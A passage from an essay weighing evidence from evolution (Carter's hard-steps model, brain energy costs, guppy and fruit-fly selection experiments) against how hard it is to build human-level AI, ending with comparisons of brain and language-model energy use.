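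The gap between crows and humans is more serious, because no other known lineage has crossed it. An animal's way of solving problems might also be a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. If crow intelligence is like that, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard ours was to evolve. So convergence supports the premise well for the evolution of clever animals from early nervous systems, but hardly at all for the step from clever animals to humans.

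### Whether the first technological species prevents a second

If the last stretch was easy too, we might expect several species to have completed it. One reply is that the first species to develop technology prevents a second from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, which they say include all the other hominids, and are now firmly established as the dominant tool users. If this is typical, most civilisations will have no equally intelligent neighbours, even if such neighbours could easily have evolved.

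Shulman and Bostrom add that this might not happen if most intelligent species could not build technology. A planet could then have several such species at once. But most clever animals on Earth can handle tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) similarly reply, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins or other primates before our species drove its rivals out. Their main example is Neanderthals. However, it is still debated whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. The two groups also had a recent common ancestor that already had a large brain, so Neanderthals are weak evidence that anything like human intelligence evolved twice from the level of an ordinary ape.

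Humans have also dominated the planet for only a short time. The ancestors of crows and octopuses had many millions of years with no technological species to stop them. But the absence of an earlier technological species is partly a selection effect too. If another species had developed technology first, its members would be asking these questions and humans might never have evolved. A civilisation that prevents others from arising will normally find that it was the first. Mills and colleagues note that traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago might be missing or hard to recognise, but there is no evidence that one existed.

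The reply therefore answers an objection to the premise but gives no evidence for it. It also raises a question about timing, because if human-level intelligence evolves easily, some species should probably have reached it much earlier in Earth's history.

### Carter's hard steps and Hanson's locks

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He compared how long a planet like Earth stays habitable with how long intelligent observers would take to evolve there, on average, if it stayed habitable indefinitely. We don't know that average, but it depends on biology, while the habitable period depends mainly on the physics of the Sun. Carter saw no reason why the two should be similar, so the average is probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period.

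If intelligence took much less time to evolve, on average, than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would often do so late in their habitable period. Humans appeared late, so Carter concluded that the average time is much longer than the habitable period. Shulman accepts part of this reasoning. If intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the habitable period, that would have strongly suggested that it evolves very easily. It took about four-fifths of the period, so it probably doesn't evolve that easily.

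Carter attributed the delay to hard steps, essential transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom quote Robin Hanson's illustration, in which someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took roughly their usual time, while the other three took similar times to one another, even though their averages range from 1 to 100 hours.

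This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in one minute as in any other. In the successful attempts, three hard locks open at almost random moments in the hour. These moments divide the hour into four gaps that average about 15 minutes, including the time left at the end. Replacing the 100-hour lock with one that takes a million years would make successes far rarer, but it would hardly change how long each lock took in the successful attempts.

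Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, applied the same reasoning to the origin of life. The oldest traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old, but life could have started this early on Earth even if it rarely starts at all. If several hard steps had to follow, intelligent observers would rarely have evolved on planets where life started late. Brewer and colleagues likewise conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out a universe in which life is rare.

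The habitable time left after intelligence evolved gives a limit on the number of hard steps. Suppose each step has a small, constant chance of happening in any million years and must wait for the one before it. The chance of completing n steps within time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n steps before their habitable period T ends, the share that have done so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ.

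For the Earth, t/T is about 0.8 if the planet stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have produced intelligence at least as early as ours did. With seven steps the share is 0.8⁷, or 21%; with 20, about 1%; and with 100, about one in five billion. Carter at first expected the Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. Mills and colleagues say he allowed only one or two hard steps, while Shulman and Bostrom give his limit as three. He reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

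The formula also works in medicine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) reports that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to describe the appearance of cancer, and have since confirmed the pattern of timing it predicts. This shows what happens when a process depends on several rare events in a row, but not whether the evolution of intelligence is such a process.

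The most useful result for the argument from evolution is that few hard steps probably happened recently. Suppose human intelligence was the last of five hard steps and the other four happened at random times over the previous 4.5 billion years. Each of those four had about a 1 in 750 chance of happening in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step happened in that period, and Shulman thinks the same is probably true of the whole history of primates. Engineers who had built something as clever as an early ape would therefore not expect to need many more steps that each required extraordinary luck.

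They might still face a hard step. The timing of evolution on Earth limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each was. A single step that succeeds on 1 in 10^1000 planets would be consistent with that timing.

Some kinds of luck don't affect timing. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls a development a "try-once" step if it either succeeds or fails for good. Shulman and Bostrom describe a potentially important case in which nervous systems evolve readily, but most kinds cannot be extended into human-level brains. Suppose the first kind to appear fills every role and keeps out the rest. Most planets will then be stuck with a poor design. Planets where the first kind happens to be extendable will develop on the usual schedule, and nothing in their history will show that they were lucky.

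### Whether the Earth was ready earlier

Carter rejected a short average time for intelligence to evolve partly because he couldn't think of any reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues (2025) reply that geologists can suggest several. Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, and oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago.

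Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. An open fire needs nearly 88%, so industry based on combustion needs more oxygen than people do. The Earth has therefore been reliably suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. On this account, humans appeared late because the planet became suitable late, and no step in their evolution had to be improbable.

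A lack of oxygen explains some delays better than others. Complex cells probably needed no more than 0.4% of the present oxygen level, and the first animals perhaps 1% or less, which may have been available long before animals appear in the fossil record. In one experiment, researchers let clusters of yeast evolve at different oxygen levels. The clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of the present level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. Small amounts of oxygen might therefore have held back large organisms instead of helping them. But the single-celled ancestors of animals may have responded differently, because they probably had whip-like tails that could move water past them, and yeast does not.

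Mills and colleagues also have to explain why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are also fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as Carter's model predicts.

One explanation is that other origins left no trace. Plants and algae make their food in structures that descend from bacteria that lived inside their ancestors' cells, and biologists long thought this merger was unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from different bacteria around 100 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If a similarly small group had died out a billion years ago, probably nobody would know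 that its ancestors had gone through such a merger.

Another explanation is that the first organisms to develop an ability prevented others from developing it, as humans may have done with technology. They can fill all the places where a rival might have developed it. They can also destroy the conditions that made their own origin possible, which Bains and Schulze-Makuch call "pulling up the ladder". For example, life probably began without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it to the air.

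These explanations show that a unique event need not have been improbable. They don't show that any of the five was likely, and Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. Some models suggest that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen would eventually have reached modern levels. But if the environmental changes were unlikely, they would be hard steps, even if no biological step was hard. The coincidence that interested Carter would also partly remain, because there is no obvious reason for a planet's air to become breathable shortly before its star makes it uninhabitable.

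That would matter a great deal to someone looking for aliens but very little to an engineer, who does not have to wait for oxygen to build up in an atmosphere. The delay also strengthens the case for the premise in one respect. Suppose the final steps to human intelligence could begin only 400 million years ago and the Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years. Humans would then have appeared 27% of the way through the available period. By Carter's formula, 27% of successful planets would be this early if one hard step remained at that point, but only 7% with two and 2% with three. Shulman and Bostrom note that built-in delays tighten the limit on the number of hard steps.

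Observations of other planets could eventually test the two accounts. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If the origin of life or of photosynthesis was a hard step, such atmospheres should be rare.

### Responses to the reassessment

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* uses a model based on hard steps to predict how widely aliens spread. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that Mills and colleagues' criticism of hard steps has reduced that model's impact, but it does not test the criticism.

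Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) offer a more substantial response in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that two transitions were inherently difficult, the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language, and that the usual list of five omits both. Carter originally proposed similar candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

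In each case, a code and something that can interpret it had to appear together. Cells need molecular machinery to read genes, but the instructions for building that machinery are in the genes. Similarly, a new word is useless until somebody understands it, and nobody can learn a word that nobody uses. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that a population might reach such a transition only along a narrow path, and that small deviations would push it away.

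This is a plausible reason why language might be rare, and it would add a hard step that the evidence from convergent evolution does not rule out. But Prokopenko and colleagues call their wider claim a conjecture, and evolution may still be likely to follow a narrow path if many populations have a long time to find it. Engineers might not have to find that path, because a system that learns from human text starts with a language that already works. This difficulty could therefore make civilisations rare without making artificial intelligence hard to build.

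## When selection favours intelligence, and what a brain costs in energy

Natural selection does not aim at intelligence, so a larger brain spreads through a species only if the animals that have it leave more offspring than the animals that don't. Written as an inequality, the condition is

B > C

B is the number of extra surviving offspring an animal gains over its life from what the larger brain lets it do. C is the number it loses by growing and running that brain. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* states the same condition in words: the burden of a larger brain is justified only where selection for cognitive abilities is strong enough.

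A short life can reverse the result. Imagine an animal that starts breeding at age one and raises four young a year. A mutant with a larger brain grows more slowly and starts breeding at two, but it finds more food and raises six young a year. The mutation costs the four young that the animal would have raised in its second year, and gains two in every year after that. If the animals die at age T, the larger brain pays when

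2(T − 2) > 4,

which means that T must be more than four years. Over ten years the mutant raises 48 young and an ordinary animal 36, so the larger brain spreads. If predators kill nearly every animal by the age of three, the mutant raises 6 and the ordinary animal 8, and the larger brain disappears. It would have been just as good at finding food in either case. (In a growing population the larger brain does even worse, because young born early start breeding sooner.)

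In real animals, the brain can also change T. A clever animal may escape predators and live longer, but its brain may use energy that would otherwise go to repairing the rest of its body.

### The energy a human brain uses

According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, an adult human brain weighs about 1.35 kg and needs roughly 400 kilocalories a day, which is about 20 watts. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives the brain's usual share of resting energy as 3–4% in mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) notes that brain tissue uses ten times as much energy per gram as muscle.

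Thinking hard adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory of studies that tracked the brain's glucose consumption and blood flow. A brain working on a demanding task used only about 5% more energy than a resting one, or roughly one extra watt. An animal must therefore supply its brain with nearly as much energy on days when nothing difficult happens. For the brain to be worth having, intelligence must help often enough, or in important enough situations, to make up for this constant energy use.

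The brain's energy use, relative to the body's, peaks in childhood. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used existing brain scans to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood, and compared it with the energy the whole body uses at rest. At birth, the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 52.5% of resting energy use in boys and 59.8% in girls. It rose to a peak of about 66% in boys and 65% in girls, which PsyPost places at around age four. Older estimates had put the brain's share at 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds, so researchers had thought it was highest at birth. A growing brain uses some glucose as building material instead of burning it, so the new percentages are not exactly shares of energy.

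Children's bodies grew most slowly at the ages when their brains used the most glucose, and growth sped up again as the brain's demand fell. Kuzawa and colleagues think the body has to slow its growth to supply the brain with energy. The timing alone can't prove this, but it fits the example of the imaginary mutant above, whose larger brain made it start breeding late.

Much of the energy the brain uses for signals goes to carrying them between neurons. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that computation in the cortex takes only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication takes 3.5 watts. They define computation as the work a neuron does to combine its inputs into an estimate, which it expresses in the timing of its electrical pulses, or spikes. Communication is carrying those spikes along nerve fibres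 and across synapses, the junctions between neurons. Most of the brain's remaining energy is used for upkeep, used by parts of the brain outside the cortex, or lost as heat when cells turn glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers them.

The ratio of 35 depends on how one separates computation from communication, and it was just over 20 in an earlier draft of the work. Either way, communication uses much more energy. Levy and Calvert also calculated that neurons would get the most information from each unit of energy if it took about 2,000 incoming signals to trigger a spike. This is close to the number they derived from data, which suggests that selection has adjusted neurons for efficiency. Even so, a neuron's computation uses about a hundred million times the theoretical physical minimum energy.

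### Guppies with larger brains

Species with larger brains often survive better in new places, but species differ in many other ways too. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues therefore changed brain size within one species by breeding guppies, small fish from Trinidad. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The researchers started three separate populations with 75 breeding pairs each. They let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and weighed their brains. They bred a large-brained line only from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and a small-brained line only from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest.

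Brain size in guppies has a heritability of about 0.63, so the breeder's equation predicts a fast response to selection. After two generations, the lines selected for large and small brains differed by 9% in relative brain size. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation they differed by 15.4% and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons.

To test learning, the researchers put up cards with two or four symbols at the ends of each tank and left food at the end with the right number. Later they put up the cards without food and recorded which end the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred one number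 of symbols.

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish were fed only during training and testing, so every fish must have eaten then. Untrained fish from the same lines had also shown no significant preference for either number. These points answer the most obvious objections. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, later found that large-brained males were quicker to learn a maze that led to females. But when the same research group repeatedly switched which choice earned a reward, brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

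The fish's larger brains also came with disadvantages. Guts were 20% smaller in males and 8% smaller in females, and the females had 19% fewer young in their first litters. Females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks, and the large-brained lines had weaker innate immunity, the body's general defence against infection.

Large-brained guppies also died sooner, even with plentiful food. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept 60 guppies in separate tanks with no predators and almost as much food as they could eat. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average and the small-brained fish for 1,274. The researchers suspect that fish with larger brains invest less in repairing their bodies, but they had not yet measured the fish's metabolic rates.

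When a predator was present, large-brained female guppies survived somewhat better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no real difference to males. The team put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of males and females and of large- and small-brained fish, and later added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies. After 13 weeks with the predator, about 50% of the large-brained females had survived, compared with 44% of the small-brained females. Among males, the figures were 38% for large-brained fish and 40% for small-brained fish. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may have spotted them more easily, which would have cancelled any benefit of being cleverer.

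A rough calculation shows that, for females, the survival benefit of a large brain could nearly balance the loss from smaller litters. A large-brained female was about 1.15 times as likely to survive 13 weeks with a predator, but had 0.81 times as many young in a litter. If she breeds after one such period, her expected number of young is 0.81 × 1.15, or 0.93 times that of a small-brained female. After two periods, it is 0.81 × 1.15², or 1.07 times. This assumes that later litters are also 19% smaller, which may be wrong, and it ignores the other disadvantages of a large brain. Early deaths can leave an animal too little time to benefit from a large brain, as in the imaginary example, but a predator makes the brain more valuable if it helps the animal avoid those deaths.

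### Fruit flies that learn faster

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected flies for their ability to learn, regardless of any effect on the brain. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later, the researchers offered both jellies without quinine. Flies that remembered which one had been bitter avoided it, and the researchers arranged for those flies to contribute more to the next generation.

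The experiment ran for 51 generations, but the flies were clearly better at the task after 15 to 20. They had evolved both faster learning and better memory, and they also did better with foods they had not met before. The New York Times (2008) reported that when researchers made larvae compete with another strain of fly for a small amount of yeast, about half of the fast learners survived, compared with 80% of ordinary flies. It also reported that fast learners lived about 15% shorter lives.

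The same trade-off appeared when researchers selected for long life instead. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse than ordinary flies at learning about smells when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Using the ability to learn also had a drawback, since fast learners that had to learn something every day laid fewer eggs than those that did not.

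Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that costs like these may be why wild fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. The improvement took less than a year, since a fruit fly generation takes about two weeks, and it used genetic variation the flies already had. So if wild flies learn less well than the improved flies, it is probably because better learning would not have left them with more offspring, not because selection couldn't produce it.

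Selecting for better learning does not always produce it. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports an attempt with a different test, in which selection changed the flies' climbing but not their learning. Even the successful experiment improved only a simple kind of learning that flies already had. The guppy and fly results are good evidence about the early stages of the evolution of intelligence, but neither experiment produced a new kind of mind.

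### Why human brains grew

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about four million years. Some explanations address how our ancestors got enough energy to support such a brain, and others address how they benefited from it.

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed, in their expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a richer diet let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut, and that the energy saved went to the brain. The gut, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and ours is only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight. The guppies fit this hypothesis well. In comparisons among frogs, and among cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, species with larger brains also tended to have smaller guts.

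*Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* describes how Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no tendency for mammals with larger brains to have smaller guts, or to have smaller versions of other organs that use a lot of energy. Mammals with larger brains did tend to carry less fat. Fat and intelligence may be alternative ways to survive a food shortage, since a fat animal can wait for it to end while a clever one looks for something else to eat. Humans are an exception, with plenty of both. Navarrete's result rules out a general trade-off between gut and brain size across mammals, but our ancestors could still have evolved smaller guts that freed energy for larger brains. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello herself was wary of extending the guppy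 result to other species.

Our ancestors may also have used more energy overall. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured the daily energy use of humans and other great apes. After allowing for body size, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, roughly what a human brain needs. To use that much more energy, our ancestors must have had more or better food.

Cooking is one possible source of the extra energy, because cooked food is easier to chew and gives the body more energy. Scientific American's *Expensive Organs* mentions both hunting and cooking as ways our ancestors might have got more energy from less food. But *Homo erectus*, whose brain was already much larger than an ape's, appeared almost two million years ago, and the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are only about a million years old. Earlier fires may have left no traces, but on present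 evidence cooking explains the later growth of the brain better than the start of that growth.

None of this explains what the extra brain was for. The social brain hypothesis holds that animals in complicated societies need larger brains to keep track of allies and rivals. Researchers have often tested it by checking whether species that live in larger groups have larger brains. *The meaning of social complexity* (2025) calls the results ambiguous and argues that researchers need a better definition of social complexity. A herd can be large without its members having complicated relationships. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. But diet and social life are related, and researchers can't run an experiment on primate evolution that holds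 one of them constant.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) tried to separate the causes with a mathematical model in which a growing individual divides its energy among brain, body and reproduction. Brain tissue uses energy, but it also lets the individual learn skills that bring in more. They varied the problems those skills had to solve. Some were ecological, such as finding food alone, while others involved cooperating or competing with other people. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when about 60% of the problems were ecological, 30% were cooperative and 10% involved competition between groups.

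Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because people could rely on what others knew. Competition between individuals did little to enlarge them. The ecological problems led to large brains only if people could keep gaining skills as they aged, perhaps by learning from others. The exact percentages deserve little confidence because they come from choosing the mixture to fit one species. But the model shows that difficult food-gathering could be enough to favour a large brain without an arms race of social cunning.

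In 2024 González-Forero published a model that complicates this. Brains again grew to human size, but selection acted directly on the number of mature egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, not on brain size. The genes that increased the number of follicles also happened to increase brain size, so in this sense the large brain was partly a by-product. Breeders often see the same effect when they select for one trait and another changes with it.

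A by-product can still be useful. In the model, the link between brains and follicles appeared only when food was hard to get and people could accumulate skills, so the brain still had to help obtain the energy it used. The finding also depends on how the model represents reproduction. If the finding is right, the inequality applies to the combined effects of the genes, and a brain could grow larger than its own benefits would justify.

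Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, asks why no other species developed an intelligence like ours. He doubts that the brain's energy demand is the answer, because animals have many ways to meet it, such as eating richer food, hunting together, or moving more efficiently. He also doubts that such a brain is especially hard to grow, because the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, and altering the activity of a single gene in mice increased the number of cells that produce neurons. He concludes that selection normally does not retain human-like intelligence, because it brings harmful emotional, social and environmental effects along with its benefits.

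If Arold is right, the rarity of human-level intelligence is weak evidence of how hard it is to build. An engineer can keep a design that would have died out in the wild. But his evidence does not exclude the alternative, that evolving such intelligence required a very unlikely step. Although many animals have some of the necessary traits, one species may still be very unlikely to acquire them all.

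### How limited energy shapes brains

A brain with a limited energy supply has to use it sparingly. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed more than a century ago that nervous systems save material, space and time. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, Akarca attributes these savings to selection, since animals that waste less energy have more left for survival.

Brains save energy partly by keeping most neurons quiet. After upkeep, the human cortex has roughly 3.9 × 10^20 molecules of ATP a minute left for spikes. It has about 19 billion neurons, and each spike uses about 2.2 billion molecules, so a neuron can fire about nine times a minute on average. A neuron that is signalling strongly might fire 15 times a second, so only about 1% of neurons can do this at the same time. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, gives the same figure. This figure may be too low, because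 early energy estimates relied on a model of the squid's giant nerve fibre. Scientific American's *Earlier Model of Human Brain's Energy Usage Underestimated Its Efficiency* reports later evidence that mammals use much less energy for this kind of signalling.

A neural code is sparse when few neurons are active at once. Suppose 100 neurons represent things by which of them are active. Each neuron uses 0.1 units of energy to stay alive and one more unit when active.

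| Active neurons | Possible patterns | Information in bits | Energy cost | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 10 | About 17 trillion | 44 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 50 | About 10^29 | 96 | 60 | 1.6 |

The group can represent the most information with 50 active neurons, but it represents more per unit of energy with ten. The best number is about 16, which gives 2.3 bits per unit of energy. With only one active, most of the energy goes to keeping the others alive. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses Levy and Calvert's estimate to argue that a few neurons firing strongly use less energy than many firing weakly, because every neuron that sends a signal adds to the energy used for communication.

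Brains also save energy by keeping their wiring short. If every neuron in a group connects to every other, 100 neurons need 4,950 connections and 200 need 19,900, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the connections. Connecting every neuron to every other in a larger brain would therefore take too much wiring. *Beyond scaling* describes different ways animals deal with this. Rodents have mostly kept their brains small, while in primates a smaller share of neurons have long-range connections as the brain grows. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* argues that such savings probably reduce larger brains' computing power.

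Zahid Padamsey and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of adult mice for two to three weeks, until the mice had lost about 15% of their weight, and then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The currents at synapses were weaker, which reduced the energy used on them by 29%. The neurons still fired as often as in well-fed mice because they had also become easier to excite.

But their signals were less precise. Neurons in this part of the cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the hungry mice they responded to a 32% wider range of angles. The mice could still see, but they were worse at telling similar angles apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that normally signals how much fat the body has stored, restored the precision. The brain's energy use is therefore not fixed, and the extra energy a well-fed mouse uses makes its vision more precise.

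### Whether scarcity made brains cleverer or only cheaper to run

The case against the argument from evolution holds only if limited energy was necessary for general intelligence. The experiments give this claim little support. Kawecki told The New York Times that his team had kept flies on very poor food for 30 generations, and that they adapted to it but became worse at learning. Padamsey's mice lost precision within weeks. The flies had evolved, while the mice had adjusted temporarily, but a shortage of energy left both less capable.

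Something similar may have happened to humans. *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) found that human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years by more than changes in body size would predict. Hawks suggests that poorer nutrition may have been a cause. But Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed a later collection of skulls and found no such decline. A smaller brain is also not necessarily less intelligent.

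The growth of the human brain is also hard to explain by scarcity, because the main explanations of how our ancestors fuelled it involve richer food or a larger energy supply. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, describe every species as balancing complex behaviour against low energy use, and say that in humans the balance favours complex behaviour. This fits a finding by Gabriel Castrillon and colleagues, cited in *The Sv DC Field*, that the networks linking the frontal and parietal lobes, which support planning and attention, use about 67% more energy per gram than those for sensation and movement.

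Opponents can reply that efficiency made intelligence possible on a limited energy supply. If each human neuron used twice as much energy, a brain running on 20 watts could have only half as many neurons. This is a good reason to think that an animal could not have become as intelligent as a human without an efficient brain. It doesn't show that efficiency produces intelligence, and a machine with a larger power supply might be intelligent without being efficient.

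They can also point out that life was hard in ways other than a lack of energy. Tubers deep underground and nuts in hard shells are rich in energy but difficult to get, so an animal that can work out how to reach them gains a lot. Grass is easy to find but gives little energy, so a clever grazer gains much less. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, selection favoured large brains when food was difficult to obtain and skill brought in more of it. Selection by predators can also favour intelligence, as it did in the female guppies. This supports the idea that animals needed challenging problems, but not that they needed to be short of energy while solving them.

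The best remaining argument for scarcity is that a brain with limited resources cannot store every case it meets, so it has to find general rules. This is plausible, and it would link the energy limit directly to the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but the guppy, fly and mouse experiments did not test it. Testing it in animals would mean restricting their energy for many generations while keeping the rewards for learning the same. In an artificial network, an engineer can impose the limit and leave everything else unchanged.

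## What machine learning has in place of survival pressure, an energy budget and a long history

Brains evolved over a long history, with scarce energy and the risk of death. Machine learning might have a substitute for one of these conditions and lack the others. Several groups have limited the energy or wiring of artificial networks, and their results are relevant to the claim that machine learning has no counterpart to any of these conditions.

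### Networks that have to save energy

In 2022 Abdullahi Ali and colleagues trained a network whose only task was to keep its own activity low. They showed it handwritten digits in counting order, so that a 4 always followed a 3. Each image made the network's units more active, and because the network couldn't block the images, it had to predict them to cancel their effect. After training, some units predicted the next digit and suppressed the response to it, much as some neuroscientists think the brain does. So a network can learn something about its surroundings just by saving energy, though this one would have learned nothing if it had been able to save energy by blocking the images instead.

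Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues (2023) limited wiring instead. They gave each of a network's 100 units a position in an imaginary box, then trained the network to remember where a goal was and choose a step towards it. Training reduced a total that counted the connections as well as the mistakes, roughly

total = task error + γ · Σ |w| · d

Here w is the strength of a connection, d is its length, and γ sets the weight of the wiring penalty. A connection of strength 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds as much to the penalty as one of strength 2 over a distance of 1. The full formula also depended on how easily signals could travel by other routes. The networks developed clusters of neighbouring units with few long connections between them, as brains do. They learned the task about as well as networks whose penalty ignored distance.

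In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connections had to be zero. The circuits became simpler and easier for people to follow, but a model of a given size became less capable. The argument for scarcity depends on limits making networks better at unfamiliar problems, and none of these experiments showed that.

### What brains and chips use

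Chiel and colleagues point out that the world's largest supercomputer uses more than a million times as much power as a human brain and still doesn't approximate human intelligence, but such machines mostly run scientific simulations. They also cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take far more energy than the United States produces in a year. Because the calculation relies on figures from a project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, it estimates the energy needed to copy the brain's cells, which may be much more than is needed to match what those cells achieve.

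A language model allows a fairer comparison. Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, is smaller and older than today's leading models, but Meta reported that training it took 6.4 million chip-hours. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, training used about 9 million kilowatt-hours. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, so the model needed roughly 2,600 times as much energy to learn.

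The comparison is very different once the model is in use. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations for this model. If a chip manages 100 trillion useful operations a second, each token takes 1.4 milliseconds and about 2 joules, and an average word takes a little under 3 joules. The brain of someone speaking 150 words a minute uses 8 joules per word. These assumptions could easily be wrong by several times, but they put the model's and the brain's energy use per word in the same range.

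A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard question uses about 20,000 joules, as much as a brain uses in 17 minutes. But many people can use the same trained model, whereas each person has to grow and educate their own brain. The energy used to train Llama 3 70B comes to less than one kilowatt-hour per person if divided among ten million users.

### Whether engineers need efficiency

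A larger brain uses energy that an animal might otherwise have used to produce offspring. A company building a larger model can keep buying electricity for as long as customers or investors fund it. Models that used thousands of times more energy to learn than a brain does can already hold conversations and write programs, so those abilities don't require the brain's efficiency.

Cost still affects how engineers design models. In an ordinary network layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next, and the chip performs a multiplication for each connection every time the layer runs. Chiel and colleagues contrast this with the brain, where connections and activity are sparse. They note that energy use in such chips grows with the square of the number of units, while the brain's grows only in proportion to its number of neurons. Many recent language models avoid some of this computation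 by using only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token.

Large language models also use a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its input, so a document of 100,000 tokens needs 32 gigabytes. These figures would be eight times larger if its designers had not let groups of components share the same stored numbers.

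Machine learning has something like an energy budget. The main difference is that a company can raise its budget when a larger model looks worthwhile. Within a given budget, a more efficient design lets engineers train a larger model or run it for longer, so efficiency can indirectly increase ability, as it did in brains.

### What a genome can pass on

Engineers can buy more energy, but they don't have the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever ways of learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by a mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. An artificial neural network, by contrast, usually starts with random connections and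 can't do anything useful until it is trained.

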